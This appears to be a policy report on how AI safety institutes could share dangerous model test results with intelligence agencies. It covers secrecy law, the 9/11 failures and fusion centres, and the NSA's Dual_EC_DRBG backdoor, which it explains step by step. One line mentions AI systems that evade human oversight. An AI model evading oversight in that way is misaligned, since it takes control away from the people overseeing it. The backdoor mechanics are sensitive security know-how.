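Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must be dismissed. The company's agreement can supply that authority, so its lawyers should check which agencies the agreement names. They should also check what it promises about confidentiality, because a journalist could request the test report under the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI could refuse under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In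 2019 the Supreme Court decided that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

The NSA has its own rules for accepting the material. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons" only for listed purposes and under procedures that the attorney general approves. US persons include most American companies, so the order protects the AI developer as well as its customer.

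Foreign intelligence is one of the listed purposes. A lone hacker in Ohio would mainly be a matter for the FBI, but the friend in Leeds gives the NSA a better reason to keep the logs. Defense Department procedures generally allow up to five years to decide whether information about an American qualifies for permanent storage. The tip doesn't entitle the NSA to read the customer's email, which would normally require a court order.

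### What the state can classify

The NSA's analysts write an assessment and mark it Top Secret. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows this on four conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify information makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information concerns one of eight subjects, such as intelligence methods, codes, weapons of mass destruction, or science and technology related to national security.
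4. The official can identify or describe the damage that its exposure could do.

The NSA's assessment meets the second condition, but the company's own report doesn't. The company paid for the tests and still has the results. Officials can restrict the copy in their files, but that doesn't give them control of the report under the order, which defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to information it originated. No agency originated the company's report. The company could therefore tell the controller's manufacturer about the flaw immediately, even though the NSA's account of the same flaw is Top Secret.

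This also helps answer the question about code-breaking research that companies fund themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their 2026 findings after consulting officials, and nobody has said the government classified the companies' own work. If the NSA wants to require clearances for the companies' researchers, it will probably need the companies' consent, a condition in a government contract, or a new law. Export controls could help, since they can stop a company from giving technology to foreign nationals, but they don't make information secret from Americans.

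Congress has made two exceptions for private work. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their materials is secret from the moment it exists, whoever created it, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. If a model combined public facts into a correct weapon design, its answer could be born secret, and engineers who read the logs might not realise that.

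The other exception is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Officials can renew the order each year, and the inventor can claim compensation. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device in 1978, and officials withdrew the order within months after an outcry. An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for a patent, so it is a weak way to control code-breaking research.

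### From the NSA to Britain

The NSA and GCHQ have exchanged intelligence under a bilateral agreement since 1946. American rules let the NSA give a secret report to a foreign government that will protect it. If the report named a customer in Ohio and the customer's friend in Leeds, the NSA would normally replace the customer's name with a general label, unless GCHQ needed the name to understand the threat. The friend, who isn't a US person, would get less protection.

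GCHQ can accept the report under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows it to act only for national security, to protect Britain's economic well-being against threats from abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. Its director must ensure that it obtains and discloses only what it needs for its work. A report of an American plan to break into a power network with help from Leeds would easily meet these conditions.

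Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows anyone to give information to GCHQ, MI5 or MI6 to help it carry out any of its functions, not only counter-terrorism. Doing so does not breach a duty of confidence or any other restriction on disclosure, but it must still comply with data protection law and the rules on intercepted communications. A service that obtains information for one function may use it for any of its others.

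Test results that AISI shares with the NCSC for defence can therefore probably reach the people at GCHQ who break into foreign systems. The law doesn't prevent GCHQ from using the results in this way, though GCHQ may have agreed not to.

The Data Protection Act 2018 gives rights to both Britons and foreigners. Part 4, which covers the intelligence services, requires GCHQ to process personal data lawfully and for specified purposes, and to keep only what it needs for as long as it needs it. GCHQ can set most of these duties aside where national security requires. A minister can sign a certificate as proof that the exemption is required, and a tribunal can review that certificate. AISI has to follow the stricter rules for ordinary government departments, so a person's legal protection depends on which of the two holds their data.

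GCHQ may pass the warning on to AISI if that serves GCHQ's own functions, although it would also need the NSA's permission. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 would then exempt AISI's copy from public requests. The exemption also covers anything that relates to GCHQ, including emails in which AISI's staff merely discuss the warning. Officials don't have to weigh secrecy against the public interest when they apply it, as they do for many other exemptions.

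None of these British laws would have required the company to report the danger. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend reporting duties to data centres and companies that run other organisations' computer systems, among others. They would have to tell their regulator and the NCSC about a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. As introduced, the bill would cover a break-in at a British power company but not a worrying test result at an AI developer. The changes that the Cabinet Office suggested in October might cover AI systems that evade human oversight, but the government hasn't published any wording.

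### Promises in place of statutes

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a statute of its own, so both depend on agreements with developers. These agreements are quick to write and easy to adapt when models change. But no federal statute requires the hypothetical company to tell CAISI about the virus result, and the agreements give it only limited protection if it does.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports and forced two Anthropic models offline in June. If CAISI gave the virus result to the department's export officials, they could use it to restrict the new model. The 2015 Act's ban on regulatory use wouldn't stop them, because the result isn't a threat indicator. The company would have to rely on whatever CAISI had promised. In Britain, AISI could promise not to tell GCHQ, but section 19 would let its staff do so without breaching a legal duty of confidence. The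 company's best protection is that AISI wants to see its next model and so has a reason to keep the promise.

Companies that use the White House's voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 face similar uncertainty. In June the Center for Cybersecurity Policy listed confidentiality and liability among the questions the order left open. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it resolves them.

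Congress could extend the 2015 Act's protection to reports of dangerous capabilities. Its ban on regulatory use would be a problem, though. The ban makes sense for a list of suspicious network addresses, but a regulator may need to act on a report that a new model can help someone grow a virus. A narrower law could protect the company from lawsuits and public disclosure while letting officials respond to the danger.

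### Does legal protection produce sharing?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to exchange threat indicators between computers in real time. Joining is free, and members that follow the rules get the 2015 Act's full protection. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for the program.

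| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The legal protection was in force throughout, so it can't explain these swings, but changes among a few large contributors can. The Record reported that in 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing because of security concerns, which the auditors didn't specify. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the items in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal one, more than 4 million in each. Without it, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

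The totals are also a poor measure of value, since a million stale network addresses can be less useful than one report of an unknown flaw. The auditors asked 135 participants for their opinions, but only ten replied, all of them private organisations that found the system useful. Organisations that had left might have rated it less favourably. The auditors also blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit members.

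Government departments don't always share what the law allows them to. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that in 2023 and 2024 the Commerce Department generally gave other agencies no cyber threat indicators except when it reported incidents to CISA. The finding concerns the office that defends the department's own computers, not CAISI. CISA shared no classified indicators in 2024 because it had decided that the costs outweighed the benefits.

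The lapses in the law are another test of whether its protection is useful. In autumn 2025, officials and executives worried that the government was receiving less information, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore their protection retroactively, as it did. Nobody can count the reports that cautious lawyers stopped, so the lapses don't prove that the protection is useless.

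The five developers that give CAISI their unreleased models agreed to do so although no statute protected such disclosures. Legal protection for capability reports would remove one reason to withhold them, but a developer is more likely to report again if CAISI responds with useful findings, such as a weakness the developer can fix.

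## US fusion centres after the attacks of 11 September 2001

Officials may wrongly believe that the law forbids sharing. In August 2001 an experienced FBI agent could lawfully have joined the search for a future hijacker, but did not because a colleague misread the rules. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress and President George W. Bush rebuilt the system for sharing intelligence about terrorism, and states and cities opened about 80 fusion centres, where local police and federal officials pool information about threats. Supporters of closer ties between AI institutes and intelligence agencies often cite the 2001 failure, but the record of the remedies is less well known.

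### Two hijackers the CIA had found

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur and knew that he had an American visa. It lost him in Bangkok soon afterwards and didn't put him on the State Department's watchlist. In March a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened it, but the officer who had followed the case had moved to other work, and nobody acted.

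The 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up, found four occasions in 2001 when the CIA or FBI could have resumed the search. The first was in January, when an informant shared by the two agencies recognised Khallad in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. Khallad had helped to direct the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* three months earlier. This meant Mihdhar had met a man the FBI badly wanted to find. But the FBI agent working with the informant didn't speak the informant's languages, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate. The CIA recorded the identification in operational reports that the FBI agent couldn't see.

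In May a CIA official assigned to the FBI, whom the commission calls "John", reread the old cables about the visa and Los Angeles. He concluded that something bad was coming, but he was thinking about Malaysia and never checked whether either man was in America. He later said the CIA played "zone defense", watching a region, while the FBI played "man-to-man", following a suspect.

On 11 June analysts from the CIA and FBI met the FBI agents in New York who were investigating the *Cole* bombing. "Jane", an FBI analyst, showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why someone had taken the pictures and where the rest were, but she didn't know. She had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that these agents knew from an earlier case. She didn't mention the reports because they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the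 Justice Department's permission. "Dave", a CIA analyst, knew about the visa, Los Angeles and Khallad, but he said nothing because he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would speak up if he knew anything. Two days later Mihdhar got a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

The last chance came through "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, who began going through the cables in her free time on 24 July because John had asked her to. By 21 August she had found the visa and Hazmi's flight, and three days later both men were on the watchlist. Jane asked the FBI's New York office to look for Mihdhar but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. When one of the *Cole* agents wanted to join the search, she told him that "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases, barred him. In fact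 the existing *Cole* case covered the search, and the NSA had approved giving him its information. The office assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he sent a request for help to Los Angeles on 11 September.

The commission thought a better search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill. Agents could then have held them over their immigration status or as witnesses, which might have disrupted the plot.

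Secrecy rules explain only part of this. The two agencies were already exchanging staff, and in June the people in one room knew most of the important facts between them. The cables had been in the CIA's files for more than a year, but nobody had made it Mary's job to find them. Once someone asked her to look, she found them in four weeks.

### How the remedies work

Within weeks of the attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which loosened restrictions on sharing information between intelligence agencies and criminal investigators. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002 and adopted many of the 9/11 Commission's proposals in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004.

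The 2004 act created the Director of National Intelligence. Before then, the head of the CIA had also led the other intelligence agencies, but mostly in name. The new director runs no spy agency but oversees a combined budget and can set common rules, such as the 2012 directive on tearlines. In principle, the director can overrule the kind of restriction that kept Dave silent. However, the defence secretary still has day-to-day control of the NSA, which limits the director's power.

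The act also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), where analysts from the CIA, FBI and other agencies work together and can read many of one another's files. Its analysts are supposed to follow threats that cross from foreign into domestic intelligence, as Mihdhar and Hazmi did. The centre keeps a classified database of known and suspected terrorists, which feeds the watchlist that border officers and police can check. The centre can't make arrests or direct other agencies' operations, so it depends on them to act.

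The Information Sharing Environment is a set of common standards, formats and privacy rules, not a computer system. Agencies keep their own databases but describe their contents in the same way, so that someone in one agency can find matching records in another. A programme manager wrote the standards but relied on departments to adopt them.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, state and city governments own the fusion centres, and the federal government supports them with grants, computer systems and staff. Local police were included because some of them had met the hijackers. In April 2001 a state trooper in Oklahoma gave the hijacker Hazmi a speeding ticket and had no reason to hold him. That encounter is a better argument for a good watchlist than for a new office, but it persuaded many people that police had to receive terrorism warnings.

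At a typical centre, police officers and civilian analysts work alongside an intelligence officer from DHS and sometimes FBI staff. DHS sponsors clearances for some local staff, usually at Secret level, and provides a secure network. A cleared analyst can read a federal report and, if the rules on that report allow it, tell an uncleared police chief what to look for.

Information travels in the other direction through suspicious-activity reports. Suppose a guard at a reservoir sees a stranger photographing the locks on a pump house and phones the fusion centre. An analyst checks the report against a national list of behaviours that can precede an attack, such as testing security or stealing uniforms. If the analyst thinks the behaviour could reasonably indicate preparation for terrorism, the report goes into a system that other centres and the FBI can search, and the FBI decides whether to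 investigate. A witness told the January 6 Committee that reports came by telephone, text message and online form, from sources including emergency medical staff, utilities and social media companies.

Most of the listed behaviours have innocent explanations, and taking photographs is legal. The system therefore depends heavily on the analyst's judgement.

### Better sharing at the federal level

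One of the federal reforms' clearest successes came in September 2009, when the NSA gave the FBI the kind of information that Jane had not passed on in 2001. The NSA had intercepted an email from Najibullah Zazi, a shuttle driver in Colorado, to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan. FBI agents followed Zazi to New York, where he had planned to bomb the subway, and later arrested him.

Three months later, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. He failed only because the bomb was faulty and other people on board intervened. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him, and the warning had reached the NCTC. Agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. Analysts had access to both but didn't connect them. A White House review concluded that the agencies had shared the information but failed to understand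 it. Sharing had given analysts far more to read, and the important reports were easy to miss among thousands of others.

In February 2017, GAO removed terrorism information sharing from its list of high-risk government programmes, where it had been since 2005. The removal is good evidence that federal arrangements for sharing information had improved, though GAO was judging plans and systems more than attacks prevented.

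### The Senate's 2012 investigation

The state and local centres did much worse when examined. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years on its bipartisan report, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* (2012). According to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, its staff examined 80,000 pages of documents and interviewed several dozen people. They also tracked every draft intelligence report that DHS received from the centres between 1 April 2009 and 30 April 2010.

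| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Drafts sent to DHS | 610 |
| Cancelled by DHS reviewers | 188 |
| Published in unclassified form | 386 |
| Unclassified reports with some connection to terrorism | 94 |
| Reports that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop a plot | none found |

DHS cancelled 31% of the drafts. Only 94 of the remaining unclassified reports (24%) related to terrorism, and most of the others concerned ordinary crime, especially smuggling. The roughly 70 centres then operating produced an average of just over one terrorism-related report each in 13 months. More than a quarter of the 94 repeated information that the FBI had already shared, and many appeared months late.

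Reviewers rejected 40 of the drafts over privacy or civil liberties concerns. Some reports described a talk at a mosque and a Muslim group's reading list. The subcommittee also found that DHS had broken the Privacy Act by keeping reports it had judged improper to send out, according to the ACLU's *Intelligence Effort Named Citizens, Not Terrorists*. Many of the officials who wrote the reports had only about a week of training.

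Nobody could establish how much the fusion centres had cost. Federal estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*, and states had also spent their own money. A centre in San Diego used federal money to buy 55 flat-screen televisions, partly so that staff could watch the news, which they called "open-source monitoring".

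The case most relevant to AI began in November 2011, when the Illinois fusion centre reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a small water district's control system and burned out a pump. DHS intelligence officials repeated the claim as fact in a briefing that went to Congress and the intelligence agencies. Federal investigators then found that there had been no attack. Months before the pump failed, a contractor on holiday in Russia had logged in to help the district with its system. The contractor said afterwards that one phone call would have cleared the matter up. The Russian IP address in the log was real, but the centre's staff didn't know enough about the system to interpret it.

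### What defenders say

DHS called the Senate report outdated, inaccurate and too narrow, saying that the investigators had focused on what the centres wrote and ignored how local governments benefited from contact with federal intelligence officials. The criticism that the report was too narrow has some merit, because a police officer's best tip might go straight to an FBI task force and never become one of the 610 reports.

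The full Senate committee also defended the centres, crediting them with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", as Dansky (2012), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, notes. The subcommittee had looked at several such cases, including Zazi's, and found that the FBI had identified him before the Colorado centre helped. Extra help with a known suspect is useful, but the centres were supposed to provide early warning.

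Stronger evidence for the centres' value came in January 2021. Donell Harvin, who ran the fusion centre in Washington, DC, saw people online planning violence at the Capitol on 6 January. He arranged a call with other centres across the country, many of which had noticed the same thing, and had local hospitals told to prepare for casualties. By contrast, Nextgov/FCW's *House panel approves slate of DHS intelligence reform bills* (2026) describes a congressional inquiry which found that the FBI and DHS's own intelligence office received numerous tips about online threats but didn't analyse them and alert the police. The local centre's warning had little effect at the Capitol itself, because the people in charge of protecting it still didn't prepare adequately.

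Later reviews found that some of the old problems had lasted. In March 2017 three inspectors general issued 23 recommendations on sharing counterterrorism information within the US. According to their summary, reposted by The Black Vault (2017), unpredictable federal support had left fusion centres focused on staying open rather than improving, and agencies' differing clearance rules could keep local staff out of classified systems and buildings. In 2020 hackers broke into a contractor that served fusion centres and exposed hundreds of thousands of sensitive records from the FBI, DHS and police forces. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, blames wide sharing with little oversight for creating that risk.

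### From terrorism to all crimes

Most centres soon adopted a mission of "all crimes, all hazards", which covers everything from drug dealing to floods. Terrorist plots are rare, and a centre in a quiet state could go years without seeing one, while its governor and police chiefs dealt with gangs and burglaries every day. The centres had permanent staff and federal grants, so they looked for other work. Much of that work was probably useful to the police, but Congress had paid for it as protection against terrorism.

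Mission creep also led some centres to watch lawful protest. In October 2025 the Southeast Florida Fusion Center, part of the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, sent a confidential bulletin on antifa, a loose movement of left-wing anti-fascist activists. A month earlier, President Trump had signed an order purporting to designate antifa a domestic terrorist organisation, although American law provides no way to do so. Sledge (2026), in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa*, reports that the bulletin drew partly on right-wing social media accounts. In it, the centre called the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning lawyers' group, antifa's "legal representative". The centre also warned that zines, small home-made magazines, could attract recruits, and that protesters wore inflatable animal costumes to make antifa look less threatening.

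Some people who identify with antifa have committed violence, and police have good reason to look for planned attacks. But giving legal advice, printing a magazine and dressing as a frog are lawful, and a bulletin that presents them as signs of a terrorist movement could lead officers to treat ordinary protesters as suspects. The bulletin alone doesn't show whether any did so. The White House told Sledge that its policy was aimed at organised political violence.

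*Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, cites leaked emails suggesting that the FBI briefed the whole network of centres on how to support Trump's policy. Patel argues in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* (2026) that the president has turned the cooperation built after 2001 against his political opponents. But the problem is older than his presidency. While Barack Obama was president, an activist group studied official records and accused the centres of treating Occupy Wall Street protesters as potential terrorists (Common Dreams, 2013).

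### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which connects the fusion centres to the intelligence agencies, has shrunk sharply. It is the only American intelligence body with a legal duty to deliver intelligence to states and localities, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Counterterrorism Subcommittee Advances Bipartisan Legislation Refocusing DHS’s Office of Intelligence & Analysis* (2026). In July 2025 the administration planned to cut the office from about 1,000 people to 275. CBS News reported that police organisations and Jewish groups that relied on its warnings objected, as did senior Democrats in Congress, who accused the government of "senselessly" creating security gaps. The department suspended the plan within days but then reduced the office more gradually.

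By May 2026 the office had about 550 full-time staff, a source told Nextgov/FCW. That month the office told Senate staff that it had lost 300 people. The two accounts may differ in their starting dates or in how they count vacancies. The administration also wants to place the office directly under the homeland security secretary, which the Senate Democrats fear would make its analysis more political. Also in May, a House subcommittee approved seven bills with support from both parties. The bills would emphasise the office's duty to share information in both directions and require more standard training in analysis, privacy and civil liberties.

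Cuts also reached the office that heads the post-2001 system. On 28 July 2026 Bill Pulte, the acting Director of National Intelligence, announced a 30% reduction in his office's staff, hours before a vote on Jay Clayton's appointment to the permanent post (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Clayton now also leads the president's AI task force, so the office that would support him on AI is much smaller than it was.

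A smaller intelligence office wouldn't necessarily produce fewer bad reports. More could get through if the office lost reviewers like those at headquarters who cancelled 188 drafts in 2009 and 2010. Critics of domestic surveillance might still welcome the cut, since the office's analysts collected information on journalists and demonstrators in Portland, Oregon, in 2020.

### Lessons for AI warning

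Mary's search is the most useful part of the story for AI institutes. AISI or CAISI could gain very little from lending a researcher to an intelligence agency unless the researcher has a question to answer and working hours to answer it. A suitable question would be whether any model tested this year can do something that a known foreign group has been trying to do. Someone should be required to repeat the question after each major release, so that the search doesn't end when one officer changes jobs.

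CAISI's staff could also repeat Jane's mistake. They work under several overlapping laws and agreements, and a tester who is unsure whether the NSA may see a result will probably withhold it. A short written guide and a lawyer who can answer the same day would help. Deadlines based on how serious the danger is would help too, since a 30-day "Routine" request would take up the entire maximum review period under Executive Order 14409.

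CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, like the 610 drafts, is a poor measure of results. Better measures would be how many findings led a developer to fix something or a defender to take a machine offline, and how many days that took.

The network of local centres is a poor model for watching AI developers. The US has about 18,000 police forces, any of which might come across a terrorist, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they can telephone one institute directly. Extra offices in between would add delays and more places where secrets could leak. A stolen file containing a working attack or a way to defeat a model's safeguards could do more damage than the police records that hackers took in 2020.

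A wide network is more useful for learning about attacks carried out with AI, because any hospital or town council could be a victim. It can also send warnings back to them. Yet the US government has been cutting this part of its system. In October 2025 CISA ended federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends cyber warnings to about 17,000 members in state and local government. The water company's engineer in the earlier example could be relying on a similar network for a warning.

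AI evidence is harder to interpret than most suspicious-activity reports, such as a guard's description of a stranger with a camera. The Illinois centre couldn't make sense of one login, and even with a week of training, few local analysts could tell whether a model's attack on a controller would work. But testers can repeat an experiment on a model, which was impossible with the meeting in Kuala Lumpur. If AISI gets a surprising result, CAISI can run the same test before either warns a minister, provided that both have the model and may discuss the details.

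The biggest difference is who holds the information. In 2001 the CIA, FBI and NSA had most of the important information about Mihdhar and Hazmi, and all three answered to the president. Congress could create a director to make them share it. Anthropic and OpenAI hold their own models, training records and customer conversations, and no such official can order them to describe an unreleased model's failures. Merging government files wouldn't supply any of that information.

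## The NSA and the compromised NIST random-number standard

In 2006 NIST, the civilian agency that now houses CAISI, adopted an NSA-designed standard for generating random numbers. It accepted the NSA's advice without being able to check it. The standard appears to have contained a backdoor, and the discovery damaged trust in NIST's other work.

### Who sets the standards

The NSA largely set American cryptography policy until the 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for security standards on the government's unclassified computers and left the NSA responsible for the systems that carry military and intelligence secrets.

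The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required NIST to consult the NSA on its standards. NIST could reject the advice, but a 1989 working agreement gave the NSA more influence than the statute did. Under it, a joint group reviewed NIST's security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies couldn't settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could then go to the president. NIST had to wait for the outcome. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in a report for the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that such a veto would have been inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the law. The agencies replaced the agreement in 2010, four years after NIST had adopted the NSA's generator.

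### Two points and a hidden number

Computers need random numbers to make the secret keys that protect messages. A random-number generator turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. It keeps a secret number, called its state, and at each step uses it to calculate an output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output, so the outputs must not reveal it.

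The NSA's generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. As in elliptic-curve cryptography, multiplying a point by a number is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In the basic version, a generator whose state is *s* does two things:

1. It multiplies Q by *s*, takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, drops the first 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
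2. It multiplies P by *s* and keeps the horizontal coordinate of that point as its next state.

The two points are related by P = *d*Q, for some number *d*. Nobody can feasibly calculate *d* from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and used it to derive one point from the other.

Suppose that *d* is 5 and the state is 7. The output comes from 7Q and the next state from 7P. Someone who sees the output and knows *d* can multiply 7Q by 5 to get 35Q, which is the same point as 7P. This gives them the next state without their knowing the 7. The actual numbers have up to 78 digits, but the calculation is just as simple. Leaving 16 bits out of the output adds little protection, because a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

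Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, tested the attack with a point they had generated themselves. They reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual* that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state in every experiment. Web servers can reveal about that much in normal use. When they set up a secure connection, they send some random numbers openly and use others to make secret keys.

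Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen's *Dual EC* (2015) describes later attacks on commercial software, again with substituted points. On a small research cluster, the attackers recovered the state from one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in under three seconds. Another version took up to 64 minutes, and Microsoft's library up to about three hours.

### How NIST came to adopt it

The NSA gave the generator to X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry, and NIST based its own standard on X9's work. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret needed for the attack. Johnson added that an open method of choosing Q was possible, but that the NSA had blocked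 the idea. He said, "I was not allowed to publicly discuss it." Kelsey later wrote that the significance hadn't been clear at the time.

NIST had no expert on elliptic curves. In notes on a draft, Kelsey admitted to "really blowing smoke" about the mathematics and asked for help from people including "one of the NSA guys", so the NSA was helping to check its own work.

NIST had two warnings before it adopted the generator. In 2005 members of X9, including NIST, learned that whoever chose the points could have kept a hidden number. In spring 2006 academics in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the output was slightly biased. Dropping many more bits from each output would have dealt with both problems. If the generator had dropped half the bits in each output, as Shumow and Ferguson later suggested, someone with the hidden number would have had to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The NSA said that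 the bias didn't need fixing, and NIST accepted this.

NIST let users generate their own points but advised against it, and it required the NSA's points in any product seeking federal certification. The NSA had argued that existing equipment already used its points. This was a weak reason to require them, because two computers can communicate even if they use different random-number generators. NIST published the standard in June 2006.

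Shumow and Ferguson gave their public warning in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and didn't know whether the designer had the hidden number. That November, Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator "under any circumstances" (*The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier on Security, 2007). NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the number, and kept the generator in the standard for six more years.

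On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence public standards. The *Times* also reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in NIST's random-number generator. Within a week NIST strongly advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 removed it from a draft revision of the standard.

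More than 50 certified cryptographic modules included the generator, but it is unclear how many people used it. It was the default in BSAFE. In the certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used free library, a bug stopped the generator from working, which suggests that few OpenSSL users ever tried it.

### What the evidence establishes

NIST staff have confirmed that the NSA supplied the generator, and the attack works for anyone who has the hidden number. But no public evidence proves that the NSA kept the number or used it to read anyone's messages. Several of the NSA's actions look suspicious, though each has a possible innocent explanation.

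| What happened | Why it looks suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA chose the points in secret | It could have kept the hidden number | It classified the work out of habit and discarded the number |
| The NSA opposed an open choice of Q | An open choice would have removed the back door | It wanted to protect equipment already in use |
| The NSA opposed fixing the bias | The fix would have closed the back door | The fix would have made a slow generator slower |
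| NIST changed the generator in March 2007 | The change made the back door easier to use | It protected earlier numbers if someone stole the state |
| The NSA reportedly paid RSA $10 million to make the generator BSAFE's default | More systems became readable | It wanted to buy products that used its own generator |

Users could mix extra data into the generator's state between requests, which often broke the link between an output and the next state. The 2007 change added a calculation that restored the link. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) proposes, explicitly as a theory, that the NSA noticed the broken link and persuaded NIST to make the change. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have protected earlier numbers without helping an attacker.

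Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave the agency's side in May 2014. He said that the NSA had wanted the generator in the standard for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had been happy for others to use different points. That account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA. He also said that nobody had made the attack work in real life with their own points, but Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others had posted a paper the month before showing that they had done so.

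Felten considered a deliberate back door "highly likely", and Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, thought it almost certain. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs in NIST's account of events that NIST or the NSA had deliberately sabotaged the standard. Felten and Rivest have the better argument, because the innocent version holds only if every explanation in the table is true, and it also has to account for a secret programme with exactly this aim. The evidence against NIST is much weaker. Felten believed its staff had acted in good faith, although the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel said there was too little information to rule out complicity.

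### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how NIST made cryptographic standards. Seven experts, including Felten, Lipner, Preneel and Rivest, wrote individual reports. They had little time and relied mainly on NIST's own briefings because many of the original documents were still under legal review.

NIST's staff blamed misplaced trust in the NSA, a small group that paid too little attention to outside criticism, and poor records of how they had handled objections. They had asked whether the generator contained a back door, when they should have asked whether to adopt a generator that could contain one. The second question was better because answering it didn't require anyone to accuse the NSA of lying or discover what it had done in secret.

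The committee concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. It recommended more technical staff, greater use of academics, open competitions to choose algorithms, and a review of the rules that required NIST to work with the NSA.

The experts disagreed about how far NIST should distance itself from the NSA. Preneel thought NIST's duty to coordinate with the agency should ideally end. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers and wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of problems in any other standard. If the NSA refused to answer, he thought NIST should treat standards with significant NSA input as tainted unless they had an acceptable proof of security. Felten and Lipner wanted NIST to keep drawing on the NSA's expertise.

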